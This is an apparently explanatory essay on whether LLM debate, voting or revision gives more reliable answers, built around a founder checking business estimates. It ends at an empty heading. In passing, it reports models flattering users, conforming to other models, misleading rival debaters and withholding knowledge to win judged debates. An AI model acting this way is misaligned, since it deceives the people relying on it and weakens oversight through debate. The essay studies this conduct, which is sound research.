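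If two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, both will be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so they will agree on about 81.3 percent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their CAPA is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

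Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes overlapped only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

Those models are now old, but newer ones look similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from a test called RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open models averaged 66 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20.

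Two models whose errors are more strongly correlated can still share fewer mistakes in total. If two judges each err on 8 percent of pairs with a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 5 percent. Two judges like the small models, which err on 34 percent with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16 percent. The stronger pair is still the better choice, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. When the two strong judges agree, they are wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for either alone and less than 1 percent if their errors were independent.

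Some of the overlap may also come from mistakes in the test. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 percent of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation among ten open judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges erred on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong reference answers made little difference. For judges as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect could be large. Suppose 3 percent of reference answers are wrong, and two judges truly err on 5 percent of pairs, independently of each other. Their measured correlation would be about 0.33, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated.

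The pattern wasn't uniform either. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safe responses, the GPT, Claude and Grok group again had highly correlated errors (0.60), but the errors of three Gemini models were about as correlated as those of the small open models (0.32 against 0.29). More capable models tend to have more overlapping errors, but no one has established why, and a particular pair may be an exception.

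### A judge can share a debater's mistake

Overlapping mistakes matter between a debater and the judge as well as between debaters. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71 percent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's answers correct, but 67 percent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

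This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct whoever gives it. Roytburg and colleagues explained most of what looked like self-preference in this way. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and underrated more accurate ones. If the founder's judge and one of her debaters both believe that large companies sign within six months, the other debater will have trouble convincing the judge otherwise.

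### Debate among models that share a bias

Exchanging arguments could in principle correct a mistake that all the models share, which voting cannot do, because one good argument might lead every model to change its answer. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) explains mathematically why this often fails in consensus debate.

In this account, a model infers the idea behind a question, called a latent concept, and answers according to it. When it reads other models' answers, it gives more weight to concepts that would make those answers likely, and the weights from each answer multiply.

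Suppose a model on its own favours the right concept over the wrong one by four to one, then reads three wrong answers, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Together the answers shift the odds by a factor of eight, so the model now favours the wrong concept by two to one. That shift would be reasonable if the answers were independent evidence. But if they came from copies of one model, or from models that learned the same misconception from the same data, they would be closer to one piece of evidence repeated three times.

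Estornell and Liu prove that, under their assumptions, the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of the models share a misconception. They also prove that when the models are identical copies, the chance that a round of debate changes the leading concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Both results assume that a model's answer depends only on its own parameters and the concept it has settled on, which largely excludes the possibility that an argument's logic persuades a model.

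*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of one model on Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. Mathematics gives the best move, so the researchers knew which answers were right. They sampled 20 answers from the model to see which moves it preferred, then ran three rounds of debate between copies. Moves that the model had chosen more than half the time at the start became more common after the debate, whether they were right or wrong.

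They describe the change with a formula. If *p*₀ is the share of copies that choose a move before the debate and *p* is the current share, the share after the next round is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)·*p*₀.

Two copies meet at random. If both favour a move, they keep it. If only one does, the move wins with probability *p*₀, the share of copies that favoured it before any debate. A move that starts at 60 percent rises to 65, 69 and then 74 percent over three rounds. The same formula applies whether or not the move is correct, so a correct move that starts at 40 percent falls to 35, 31 and then 26 percent.

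Oh and colleagues report that the formula missed the observed shares by only 2.5 percent on average, but averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions. The result also covers only one game, which most of the tested models played badly.

Users can make copies of one model differ without buying another. Oh and colleagues had the model work out a general strategy before the debate, then gave each copy a different prompt that the model had written for itself. They report a 19 percent higher win rate than ordinary debate. Some of the improvement came from working out a strategy, since that step alone raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across four games from 40 to 57 percent. These games have strategies the model may have read about, which probably helped. A business decision has no such strategies, so different prompts might only produce different wordings of the same view.

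### What does the other model know?

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives how much debate can gain from differences in knowledge. The theory represents what a model knows as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and scores an answer by how far it points in the preferred direction. Let *K* be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The gain from debate is

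√(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

This is Pythagoras' theorem, because the other model's private knowledge counts only where it is at right angles to what the better model already knows. With *K* = 0.8, raising the private knowledge *η* from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the gain from about 0.006 to 0.2, which is about 32 times as much. A second model that differs only slightly may therefore hardly be worth adding.

If both models contain the same knowledge, *η* is zero and so is the gain. Young concludes that debate then does no better than RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which trains a model on rewards from another model acting as judge. But the formula assumes that debate brings out all the knowledge in both models and that the judge scores it correctly, so real debates will probably gain less. The formula also leaves out random error, so even copies of the same model could help by supplying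 extra samples.

Young's result is compatible with the proposal by Irving and colleagues to train debaters by self-play, where both debaters are the same model, because the two concern different benefits of debate. Young calculates whether two models can reach a better answer than one. Irving and colleagues want debate to help a judge who knows less than the debaters recognise the better answer. A debater can help by pointing out a flaw that its opponent can also identify but has no reason to mention.

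*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers some evidence on this second benefit.

In this 2026 paper, one model proposed solutions to programming problems and puzzles, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged which were right. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was after reading just the opening argument, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Choosing a different model as the critic is therefore not enough, because the critic also has to be competent.

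Differences in knowledge can also cause problems in judged debate. Suppose one model knows how large companies buy software, another knows what the founder's product would need to pass their security reviews, and the best plan requires both. Young shows that if the reward for winning is large enough, each debater does better by holding back than by contributing to a joint answer. Debaters told never to concede are unlikely to write that plan together.

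### When a different partner makes things worse

Adding a second model to a debate adds its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Estornell and Liu ran consensus debates among six copies of one model, and among three copies each of two models. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary debate, without the improvements they propose, for GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Test | Six Llama 3 | Three of each | Six GPT-3.5 |
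|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| School subjects (MMLU) | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 55% | 56% | 63% |
| Arithmetic | 33% | 76% | 88% |

On every test, the mixed group scored higher than copies of the weaker model and lower than copies of the stronger one. The same researchers tried two other pairings, and in all 12 comparisons the mixed group scored below six copies of its stronger member. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, including those for BoolQ and MMLU in the table. When the researchers added steps to remove repetitive answers and correct misconceptions, one mixed group, GPT-3.5 with Mistral, came out ahead on BoolQ, by 87 percent to 85.

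These are old models with large differences in ability, particularly in arithmetic. Two current models of similar strength might do better together. But the experiment shows that "use a different model" is incomplete advice, because replacing three good debaters with three weaker ones can hurt the results more than the variety helps.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in voting. The strong models shared few errors with the small open ones (a correlation of 0.07). Yet a group of six strong and five small models voted correctly on 91.5 percent of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for a group of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The larger group did better on the safety comparisons, voting correctly on 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the smaller group.

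### Measure the overlap before choosing a pair

Anyone with a set of questions whose answers they know can directly measure how much the models' mistakes overlap. They can ask each model every question in a new chat, without stating an opinion, and record which answers are wrong. Suppose model A gets 40 of 200 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two other models are possible partners for it.

| | Partner B | Partner C |
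|---|---|---|
| Partner wrong | 50 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 28 | 16 |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 10 | 14 |
| Only A wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Only the partner wrong | 22 | 54 |

The third row is the product of the two models' numbers of wrong answers, divided by 200. B shares far more of A's mistakes than chance would produce (a correlation of 0.52), while C's mistakes are almost uncorrelated with A's (0.05). C could therefore correct twice as many of A's mistakes as B could, but it is also wrong much more often.

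Whether B or C is the better debate partner for A depends on how accurate the judge is. A and B disagree on 34 questions, and A is right on 22 of them, so debate with B beats A alone only if the judge picks the right side more than 65 percent of the time. With C, the threshold is 69 percent. C disagrees with A more often than B does, so the judge has more disagreements to settle. A judge who is right in 70 percent of disagreements does slightly better with B. At 80 percent, C is the better partner, with about 168 correct answers against 165 for B and 160 for A alone.

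Running A twice also helps. If A's second run repeats 30 of its original 40 mistakes and B shares 28 of them, then B differs from A barely more than A differs from itself, and another sample from A might work as well as B for less money.

Kohli found that the estimate of effective votes stabilized at around 200 questions. If two models each get a fifth of 30 questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, they should share about one mistake, so the founder could conclude very little from seeing two or three. She probably doesn't have 200 questions with known answers about her own market. She can still ask two models for the facts her decision depends on, such as how long contracts take to sign and how many customers leave each year, and look up every figure they disagree on. She should also look up the most important figures they agree on, because both models could have made the same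 mistake.

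## Let several models exchange answers and revise them

Suppose the founder asks three models how long large companies take to sign a contract, and they answer six months, six months and nine months. She could take the majority answer, or she could show each model the other two answers, with the reasoning behind them, and ask all three to try again. If nine months is correct, the majority answer is wrong, but the exchange could produce the right one if the other two models change their answers after reading the third model's reasoning. The exchange could also end with all three models answering six months.

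### The original method

In Du and colleagues' consensus debates, each copy of the model received the others' full answers, was told to use them as additional advice, and then revised its own. If the copies still disagreed after a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer became the final answer. The main experiments used two rounds and three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. The table gives the results in percent, except for the quality of chess moves, which a chess program scored.

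| Task | One answer | One answer, then self-review | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67 | 72 | 69 | 82 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77 | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| Quality of chess moves | 91 | 102 | 102 | 123 |
| Facts in biographies | 66 | 68 | – | 74 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64 | 58 | – | 71 |
| Legal chess moves | 29 | 39 | – | 45 |

Debate came first on all six tasks, but Du and colleagues compared it with a vote on only three. They left the vote out of the others because the answers were hard to compare, although one of those tasks, MMLU, is multiple choice. On school maths, debate beat the vote by four points on 100 problems. Each score has a standard error of nearly four points, so that gap could be chance. The 13-point gap on arithmetic is harder to attribute to chance.

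Some debates also reached a correct answer that no model had given at first, which a vote can't do. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40 percent, her computer restarts for 20 minutes and she has to restart the download from the beginning. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT tried again and got 160, which is right. On a set of 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

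### LLM Council

Andrej Karpathy has written a small program that lets anyone try something similar with current models. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, the program sends a question to several models, asks them to review and rank one another's answers, and has a "Chairman" model write the final response. VentureBeat reports that the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with Gemini 3 as the chair, and that the program removed the models' names from the answers before the review.

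Removing the names is sensible because authorship labels changed the scores all ten judges gave in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. But a model might still recognise a familiar style.

The council's members rank answers instead of revising their own, and the chair can overrule them. Overruling them helps if the chair's judgment is more accurate than the majority's and hurts if it isn't. In the default setup, the chair comes from the same family as one of the four competing models.

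### Nine calls against nine calls

Three models that each answer once and revise twice make nine calls, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine independent answers. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. The four-member council also makes nine calls, for four answers, four reviews and the chair's response.

Even with the same number of calls, debate uses more tokens because the models have to read one another's answers. If the question takes 100 tokens and each answer takes 300, nine independent answers use 3,600 tokens. In the debate, each of the six revisions also requires reading three earlier answers, which adds 900 tokens per revision and brings the total to 9,000. That would be enough for 22 independent answers. The difference in price is usually smaller, since companies tend to charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes.

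Giving debate and voting the same token limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same number of tokens, either. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) allowed 960 written tokens per question, either for a vote among three independent answers or for a seven-call debate. The debate's closing statements and the moderator's verdict used only about 15 percent of their share. On some sets of questions, debate still used more of its allowance than the vote did, so if debate had won there, the extra writing might have been the reason.

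*Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes a theoretical case for voting. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. In a debate among *n* models, each one must read *n* − 1 messages from the others. If each message is *m* tokens long, that leaves (*n* − 1)·*m* fewer tokens for the model's own working. If extra working never hurts, independent answers and a vote will do at least as well as the debate, unless reading the messages lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

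### What the comparisons found

An early comparison, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), was mildly discouraging for debate. It tested several methods with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, including medical exams, reading comprehension and chess. The paper compared each method's best score on each set, and Du's method beat self-consistency on two sets, tied on two and lost on three. Debate was also more sensitive to its settings, such as the number of models and rounds, and the best settings differed between sets. Someone with a new question doesn't know which settings will work best, so these scores probably overstate how well debate would do in practice.

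In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain why earlier papers had been more positive. They ran five debate methods with four models on nine tests, using about six calls per debate. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a plain single answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, so the earlier gains were real. But adding "Let's think step by step" to the question usually helped more and took only one call. On MMLU, a plain answer scored 65 percent, Du's method 75, a step-by-step answer 81, and a vote among step-by-step answers 82. Each of the five methods was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test.

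Debate did better on maths than this suggests. According to the paper's text, Du's method did worse than step-by-step prompting on all nine tests with GPT-4o-mini, but the results table shows it ahead on both maths tests. On the harder one, Du's method scored 75.4 percent and the vote 74.0, a gap of less than two standard deviations across repeated runs.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran the nine-call comparison with small models. Three debaters with three rounds each beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school maths, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions. That advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent samples from the same model. The two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens when input tokens were included.

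Other studies that gave both methods equal resources mostly had similar results. *PACE* (2026) summarises several, including one by Tran and Kiela, who found that a single model matched or beat debate when both used the same number of thinking tokens. In another, Nguyen and colleagues gave voting and debate the same text window, and voting did at least as well in 93 percent of settings. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a study of 260 configurations in which models could use tools. Adding models helped less as the single model's accuracy rose, and hurt performance when that accuracy was above roughly 45 percent. That study covered other kinds of teamwork besides debate, so the 45 percent figure may not apply to a few chatbots answering a question.

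### Revise alone

In a debate, a model both reads other answers and gets another try. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the two in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised twice and voted. In the first version of the experiment, each copy read answers and reasoning from the other nine. In the second, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third, it read reasoning about nine unrelated problems, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The table shows the percentage of questions that the final vote got right.

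| Model | Test | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Maths | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exam questions | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Exam questions | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Revision alone did better than debate in all six rows, though Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. On maths, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading other solutions to the same problem.

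The worst result for debate, Ministral's 28-point gap on maths, may be partly due to answers that ran out of space. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each maths answer to 350 tokens. When they tried that limit on the exam questions, 82 percent of Ministral's answers in debate were unusable, because reading the other answers made its own too long to finish. They kept the limit for maths but raised it to 1,024 tokens for the exam questions, where Ministral's gap was then about three points.

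The success of revision seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that models generally became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. A vote among Ministral's ten first answers to the maths problems was correct 27.7 percent of the time, and two rounds of revision alone raised that to 48.3 percent. Revision most likely helped because the first prompt allowed at most four lines of working, and revising gave the model more room to calculate. A single copy with ten times the usual output limit did about as well as a full debate or better, which supports this explanation. A reasoning model that already writes pages of working before it answers would probably gain less from revising.

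Giving every member a say can also waste the best member's knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of models fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert member's performance, even when they knew which member was the expert. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams did worse. If the founder's three models settled on seven months because two said six and one said nine, that would be the same kind of failure. The compromises did protect the teams against a member that deliberately gave bad answers, so a team may be safer for someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

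### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for these results. In a simplified version, a model's belief is an urn of balls, each marked with an answer. To answer a question, the model draws a ball, reads it and puts it back. To learn from the other models, it adds one ball for every answer it sees, including its own.

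Suppose five copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. Every copy then adds three right balls and two wrong ones, which leaves six right balls out of ten, and its chance of answering correctly is still 60 percent. In general, if a model starts with *A* balls, a share *p* of them right, and reads *N* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected share afterwards is

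(*p*·*A* + *p*·*N*) / (*A* + *N*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Each copy's chance of being right can still change in a particular debate. It rises to 70 percent if four of the five answers happen to be right, and falls to 50 percent if only two are.

Voting, by contrast, improves on 60 percent. In the same example, a vote among the first five answers is right 68 percent of the time. If the copies exchange answers once before voting, the vote is right 67 percent of the time, slightly less often because the exchange pushes all five copies in the same direction. That debate takes ten calls. A vote among nine independent answers would take one fewer and be right 73 percent of the time.

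When the model's likeliest answer is wrong, voting makes things worse, while discussion in this theory leaves the odds where they were.

#### Does the theory fit real debates?

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions. Qwen averaged 72 percent alone, 74 in a two-round debate and 77 in a vote with no debate. Llama averaged 62, 69 and 72. The vote used fewer model calls than the debate.

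With Qwen, the vote's higher average came from two tests, arithmetic (99 percent against 76 for the two-round debate) and school maths (94 against 89). On the other five tests, the debate averaged about 70 percent and the vote 69. With Llama, the vote beat the same kind of debate on five of the seven tests.

The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed fairly flat from round to round on most tests, as the theory predicts. But the published rounds appear to start after the first exchange, which sometimes lowered accuracy a lot. One copy of Qwen working alone averaged 81 percent on arithmetic, while the copies averaged 54 percent in the first published round. The theory doesn't predict a drop like that, so it seems to describe the later rounds better than the first exchange.

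Choi and colleagues also found a reason to doubt some of debate's earlier wins. Researchers mark responses with a program that extracts the final answer from each one, and the program can miss a correct answer if the format is unusual. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen scored 75 percent on school maths with debate and 67 percent with the vote. When Choi and colleagues told the model to put its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89 percent and the vote scored 94. Debate may have looked better partly because it led the copies to write their answers more consistently.

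#### When the assumptions fail

In the urn, each answer is one ball, whether it comes with a careful proof or no reasoning. This is a fair description of a model that only counts how many others disagree with it, but a poor description of one that can check their working.

Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is a prime number and someone else replies that it equals 89 × 97. Any model that can multiply can check the reply, even if it would never have found the factors, so one correct answer should outweigh any number of wrong ones. We could represent weaker checking in the urn by adding two balls for each right answer and one for each wrong answer. With three right answers and two wrong, a copy's share of right balls would rise from three out of five, or 60 percent, to nine out of thirteen, or 69 percent. Discussion would then improve its beliefs, and further rounds would tend to improve them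 more.

Choi and colleagues measured how much perfect checking would help by locking in a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. On formal logic questions, this raised Qwen's score after five rounds from 50 percent to 68 percent, compared with 54 percent for a vote. This method requires knowing the answers, but when the answer is a computer program, running a good set of tests comes close.

The theory also assumes that all the copies start with the same beliefs and see all the same answers. When the models differ, the result depends on how easily each one changes its answer. Suppose one model has 20 balls and is right 90 percent of the time, and another has five and is right half the time. After they read each other's answers, the first falls to about 88 percent on average and the second rises to 56, so their average accuracy goes up from 70 percent to 72. If the ball counts were swapped,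 the average would fall. Discussion can therefore help even if no model checks the answers, as long as the more accurate model is harder to sway. Du and colleagues saw some sign of this, since a copy rarely changed its answer about a fact when all the copies had independently agreed on it. They also got better results from prompts that made the copies less likely to change their answers.

### Where debate did win

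Defenders of consensus debate argue that most of these experiments tested a poor version of it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, partly supports them. It found that most researchers used the same design by convention, without comparing it with alternatives. In this design, every model reads every other model's full answer, and a vote decides the final answer.

Changing the design can help. Smit and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt told the debaters to agree with one another, and report that with the right setting, debate surpassed every non-debate method they had tested. But someone has to find that setting. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the goals that debaters are given. Models that aim for consensus drop useful disagreements too early,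 and models that aim to win mislead one another. They instead tell the models to work together and share informative, truthful messages. This approach found errors better than earlier kinds of debate, but that isn't enough to recommend it if a vote would have beaten those earlier kinds.

*WISE* (2025) reports a more relevant improvement. Its weighted debate among different models raised accuracy on SMART-840, a set of puzzles, substantially more than self-consistency did with similar compute. For self-consistency, each model answered independently eight times.

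Using different models is the most common suggestion. Zhang and colleagues had each debater use a model picked at random from a varied set, and reported gains for all five debate methods. The mixed groups that Estornell and Liu tested usually scored between copies of the weaker model and copies of the stronger one, so a gain could mean that better models had joined the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that when the majority was wrong after the first round, which a vote can't correct, mixed teams overturned it 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of copies. The founder would need this to happen if two of her models were wrong about contracts, but a team that readily overturns wrong majorities might overturn right ones too. In that experiment, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, but a vote among nine independent answers did about as well.

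Debate has a clearer advantage over voting when answers can't be counted. Two correct computer programs can look completely different, so a simple vote doesn't work, and Zhang and colleagues reported no self-consistency score for programming. But debate didn't always beat a single answer. On one of their two programming tests, a method called AgentVerse scored 86 percent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78 percent for a single step-by-step answer. On the other, AgentVerse scored 59 percent and the single answer scored 62. Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of news articles and found almost no improvement over the best single summary.

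### Which method to use

For a question with a short answer, the founder should start with a vote. She can ask several models of similar strength, each in a new chat, and take the most common answer, or the median if the answers are numbers. If the models had to keep their responses short, she should let them write more before giving a final answer, or have each revise its answer alone.

An exchange is worth trying when the models disagree and she can check the disputed step. *iMAD* (2025) proposes a similar system that automatically starts a debate only when one is likely to help, because a single answer is often already correct and a debate can overturn it. Waiting for a disagreement also saves money, but it won't catch a mistake that all the models share. For a plan or a piece of writing, where there is nothing to count, she can use an exchange from the start and compare the result with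 the best first draft.

One round is usually enough. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, most corrections came in the first exchange. She should keep the original answers so she can see which model changed its answer and whether it gave a reason.

Given answers of six, six and nine months, she should ask each model to break its figure into stages before showing it the others' answers. If the third model's nine months includes a three-month security review that the other two left out, she can ask a few large companies whether they require one. She'll learn more from their replies than from another round of debate.

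## Check whether the models are giving way to one another

The founder's three models answered six, six and nine months. If all three say six after an exchange, the third may have found a mistake in its reasoning, or it may have given way because the other two disagreed with it. Giving way for that reason is conformity, which is sycophancy towards models instead of users. This is a particular worry for the founder, who turned to debate because her chatbot agreed with her too easily. If models also give way to one another, debate may only change whose opinion the models adopt.

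### When every model knows what the user thinks

One way to test whether debate keeps models from being swayed by a user's opinion is to state a wrong opinion and let the models discuss it. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Too Polite to Disagree* with six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They note that earlier research had mostly studied either sycophancy in single models or consensus among several, so there is little direct evidence on the two together.

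Each model read a multiple-choice question from MMLU and a user's false claim that a particular answer was right. The models replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect", then saw one another's replies and answered again over several rounds. The majority in the last round decided the outcome.

Ordinary discussion made the models less accurate as the rounds went on. The right reply was always "incorrect", so they were agreeing with the user more after talking to one another. A model that had resisted the user could still follow one that hadn't. The smallest Llama, with 3 billion parameters, accounted for 23 to 27 percent of the other models' changes of answer, compared with an equal share of 20 percent.

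Kasprova and colleagues then tested how sycophantic each model was on its own, and gave each debater labels for the others, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The labels raised the final majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 other subjects.

Some of that gain may come from the warning itself. According to the prompt, a sycophantic model was more likely to have endorsed "the user's incorrect stance", which hints that this user might be wrong too. Random labels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though by less than the real ones. Because the user was never right, a model that contradicted everyone would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would include users who are right half the time.

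All six models saw the user's opinion, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a second model would help if it never saw that opinion. Its first answer should be free of the user's influence, but its later answers may not be once it has read the other models' answers. If the first model says six months because the founder hopes for a quick sale, and the second gives way to it, her opinion has influenced the second model indirectly. She would do better to keep her opinion from all of them.

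### Count the answers that change

The arithmetic for self-review applies to discussion too. If a group of models starts with accuracy *a*, discussion raises the average accuracy of their answers only if

correction rate × (1 − *a*) > overturn rate × *a*.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at the start. Discussion corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers and overturns 12 of the 60 right ones, leaving 58 right. Discussion therefore lowers accuracy, even though the correction rate (25 percent) is higher than the overturn rate (20 percent).

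For the inequality to hold, the correction rate has to be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the overturn rate. That is 1.5 times at 60 percent accuracy and 5.7 times at 85 percent.

These rates describe individual answers. One model in five can abandon a right answer without changing the majority, so the vote before the discussion is also worth comparing with the vote after it.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made that comparison in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ran two rounds of debate using Du and colleagues' method. They repeated each 100-question test five times. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of their ten groups answered correctly by vote, before and after debate.

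| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons across ten groups and three tests, including all ten comparisons on common-sense questions. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the losses of 7 to 8 points for the group of two Llamas and a Mistral are harder to attribute to chance. The group with one of each model improved on MMLU after debate but still scored far below the 82.6 that GPT-4o-mini achieved alone.

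Wynn and colleagues tracked the individual answers and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two shared it.

This looks like conformity, but the model may instead have been guessing. When only one model gets a question right, the question is often hard, and a lucky guess can change on the next run whether or not the model sees a conflicting answer.

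Wynn and colleagues also tried giving the models an incentive to answer correctly. Political scientists have found that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in what they say about facts, so the researchers told the models that they would receive a fixed payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The models abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. But the models only read about the payoff in the prompt. They never received it and were not trained with it, so the result is weak evidence about whether training with real rewards for correctness would work.

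### Was it the other models, or being asked again?

A model's answer can change just because someone asks for it twice. To measure conformity, researchers need to know how often that happens.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) makes this comparison in an experiment where models estimate percentages. The researchers insert an earlier estimate into the chat as the model's own reply. The next message either reports another participant's estimate or just asks the model to reconsider. If a model abandons 12 of 100 right answers when asked to reconsider and 20 when another model disagrees, the disagreement explains only about eight of the 20 losses. Bertalanič and Fortuna's test of revision alone provides the same kind of control for a whole debate.

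The answers that models switch to can also help show whether they are giving way to one another. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered alone and was then told that several others all agreed on a different answer. The models that changed their answers mostly switched to the group's answer, rather than to a range of other options. If the disagreement had only made them less certain, their new answers should have been more varied.

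Even so, the models may be responding to repetition rather than social pressure. A message saying that three models chose B also presents B three times. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in these tests doesn't depend on anyone holding the opinion. It cites research in which repeating a claim influenced a model more than the credibility of its source did. A test for this would repeat the answer the same number of times without attributing it to anyone.

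If a model gives way because an answer is repeated, hiding the other models' names won't help much, but showing each distinct answer once might. The founder could count the votes herself and show her models one argument for six months and one for nine, without mentioning that two models had said six.

Training on human approval doesn't seem to be the main cause of conformity either. Kumarappan and Mujoo report in *Not Just RLHF* that pressure from other models changed 44 to 98 percent of right answers to wrong ones, depending on the kind of pressure. Base models from four families showed the same pattern as the versions trained to follow instructions, and alignment training partly reduced it. The researchers traced the effect to layers 14 to 18, in the middle of the network, by copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones changed the answer, a method called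 activation patching. A chatbot that has been made less sycophantic towards users may therefore still give way to other models in debates.

### Disagreement that doesn't end well

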